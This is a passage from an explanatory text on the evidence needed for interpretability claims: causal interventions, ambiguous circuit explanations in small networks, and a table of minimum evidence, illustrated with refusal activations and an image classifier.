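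A model's refusal of harmful requests illustrates the causal ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. If activations in a layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that these activations are the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the mechanism would work against a new attack. The counterfactual question is which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered.

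Counterfactual questions are easier to study in a deterministic network than in medicine, where nobody can treat the same patient twice. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed, such as the later layers that may compensate, and Joshi and colleagues argue that this choice requires an explicit causal model.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half the claims could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. That estimate depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's immature terminology more than unreliable results.

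They also argue that different uses need different degrees of precision. Classifying inputs requires only that a method preserve the separation between classes. Steering a model requires identifying the right subspace, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the right element. By this standard, the hallucination results are good enough for detection within a domain but not for editing particular neurons.

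Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, divide the problem differently. They start by asking how far a result depends on the method of measurement, and whether neurons, subspaces or circuits are the right things to study. They then separate several claims that researchers often run together:

- The network represents some information.
- It uses that information to produce its output.
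- A component performs a particular operation on the information.
- Several components depend on one another in a particular way.
- The same organisation appears under other conditions or in other networks.

Most of these distinctions fall within Pearl's second step, intervention. An ablation can show that a component matters without showing how it works. Hu and colleagues report that temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the birds recover from permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that do not normally need the region.

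An example from mice shows how a series of interventions can reveal organisation. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, that side's activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time. This suggests that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

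The two proposals work well together because Joshi and colleagues help identify which kind of evidence a claim needs, and Hu and colleagues help choose between experiments of the same kind. Hu and colleagues' framework draws on past cases, so researchers have yet to test whether following it leads to more reliable conclusions.

### When several explanations pass

Even a careful series of interventions may leave more than one explanation. The network for exclusive or at the start of the report computes y = A + B − 2C, which can be read in two ways:

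- (A + B − C) − C: either input is 1, but not both.
- (A − C) + (B − C): x₁ is 1 without x₂, or x₂ is 1 without x₁.

These algorithms have different intermediate steps, but no intervention on A, B or C can favour one over the other, because both predict the same y for every combination of activations. Both use all three units, so a claim about which units belong to a mechanism can be secure even when the description of its steps is not.

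Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that which units belong to a circuit can be ambiguous too. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or, then tested every possible circuit, that is, every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output. Eighty-five circuits gave perfect answers on their own. On average, the units in each of these circuits could be labelled as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with the activations.

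They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. They then repeated both searches in networks of different sizes, with different random starting points. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and widening the hidden layers from two to five units raised the median number from 38 to 910,000.

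The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations. A circuit that gives the right answers on its own is sufficient, but the full network may rely on something else. Removing the circuit and testing the network would eliminate some candidates. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. A somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

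Either of two explanations will do for a given purpose if they make the same predictions about every input and intervention relevant to it. If they differ on an untested case, the next experiment is to test that case. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and reporting its uncertainty. The resampling test for hallucination neurons is a simple example.

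### What each claim needs

The table sets out the least evidence that would support each claim about a pair of units.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| They vary together | A correlation on fresh inputs of a stated kind that does not depend on a few extreme values | Why they vary together |
| The same feature drives both | Both respond when that feature changes alone, and neither responds when only its usual companions change | What later layers do with them |
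| They have the same effect | Realistic changes to each unit move the same outputs in the same direction by similar amounts | Whether they work together |
| They take part in the same computation | Separate and joint interventions give the results that a stated computation predicts, including at an intermediate step, and a named rival fails | Whether another description fits equally well |
| Another network has the same mechanism | The matching units there pass the same interventions, with the same intermediate step | Whether further networks have it too |

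A claim that training produced the correlation also needs a comparison with random networks, and a claim about inputs in general needs several different datasets. The rows are not a strict sequence, because a pair that fails the third test may still pass the fourth. For example, A and C in the small network have opposite effects but belong to the same computation.

Suppose units 12 and 40 in a middle layer of an image classifier correlate at 0.9 over 10,000 independent street photographs. The 95 per cent margin of error is only about 0.004, so we can be confident that the two units are strongly correlated on photographs of this kind.

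Cars and roads usually appear together, so the researcher edits the photographs to change one without the other. Both units respond when a car appears and neither responds to a change in the road, which supports the second claim. If unit 40 had responded to the road instead of the car, the correlation would have come from cars and roads appearing together in the dataset.

Next, the researcher replaces each unit's activation, one unit at a time, with its value on the same scene without the car. Replacing unit 12 lowers the "taxi" score by 1.5, and replacing unit 40 lowers it by 1.4. The other scores also change in similar ways, so the two units have nearly the same effect. Replacing both lowers the taxi score by 4.0, which is 1.1 more than the sum of the separate drops, so each unit seems to partly compensate when only the other is replaced.

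Both units may feed a later car detector whose response levels off. Alternatively, they may affect the taxi score by separate routes, with something else compensating when only one is missing. If the first explanation is right, holding the later detector at its normal value will prevent most of the fall in the taxi score from replacing both units. If the fall shrinks from 4.0 to 0.5, the researcher has good evidence that the two units take part in the same computation on these photographs. If it stays near 4.0, the proposed detector does not explain their joint effect.

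Finally, the researcher finds two units in a second network whose responses correlate at 0.9 with those of units 12 and 40. Replacing both lowers that network's taxi score by only 0.3. The second network may have a backup, or it may recognise taxis by another feature, such as the sign on the roof, so the matching responses don't establish that it uses the same mechanism.
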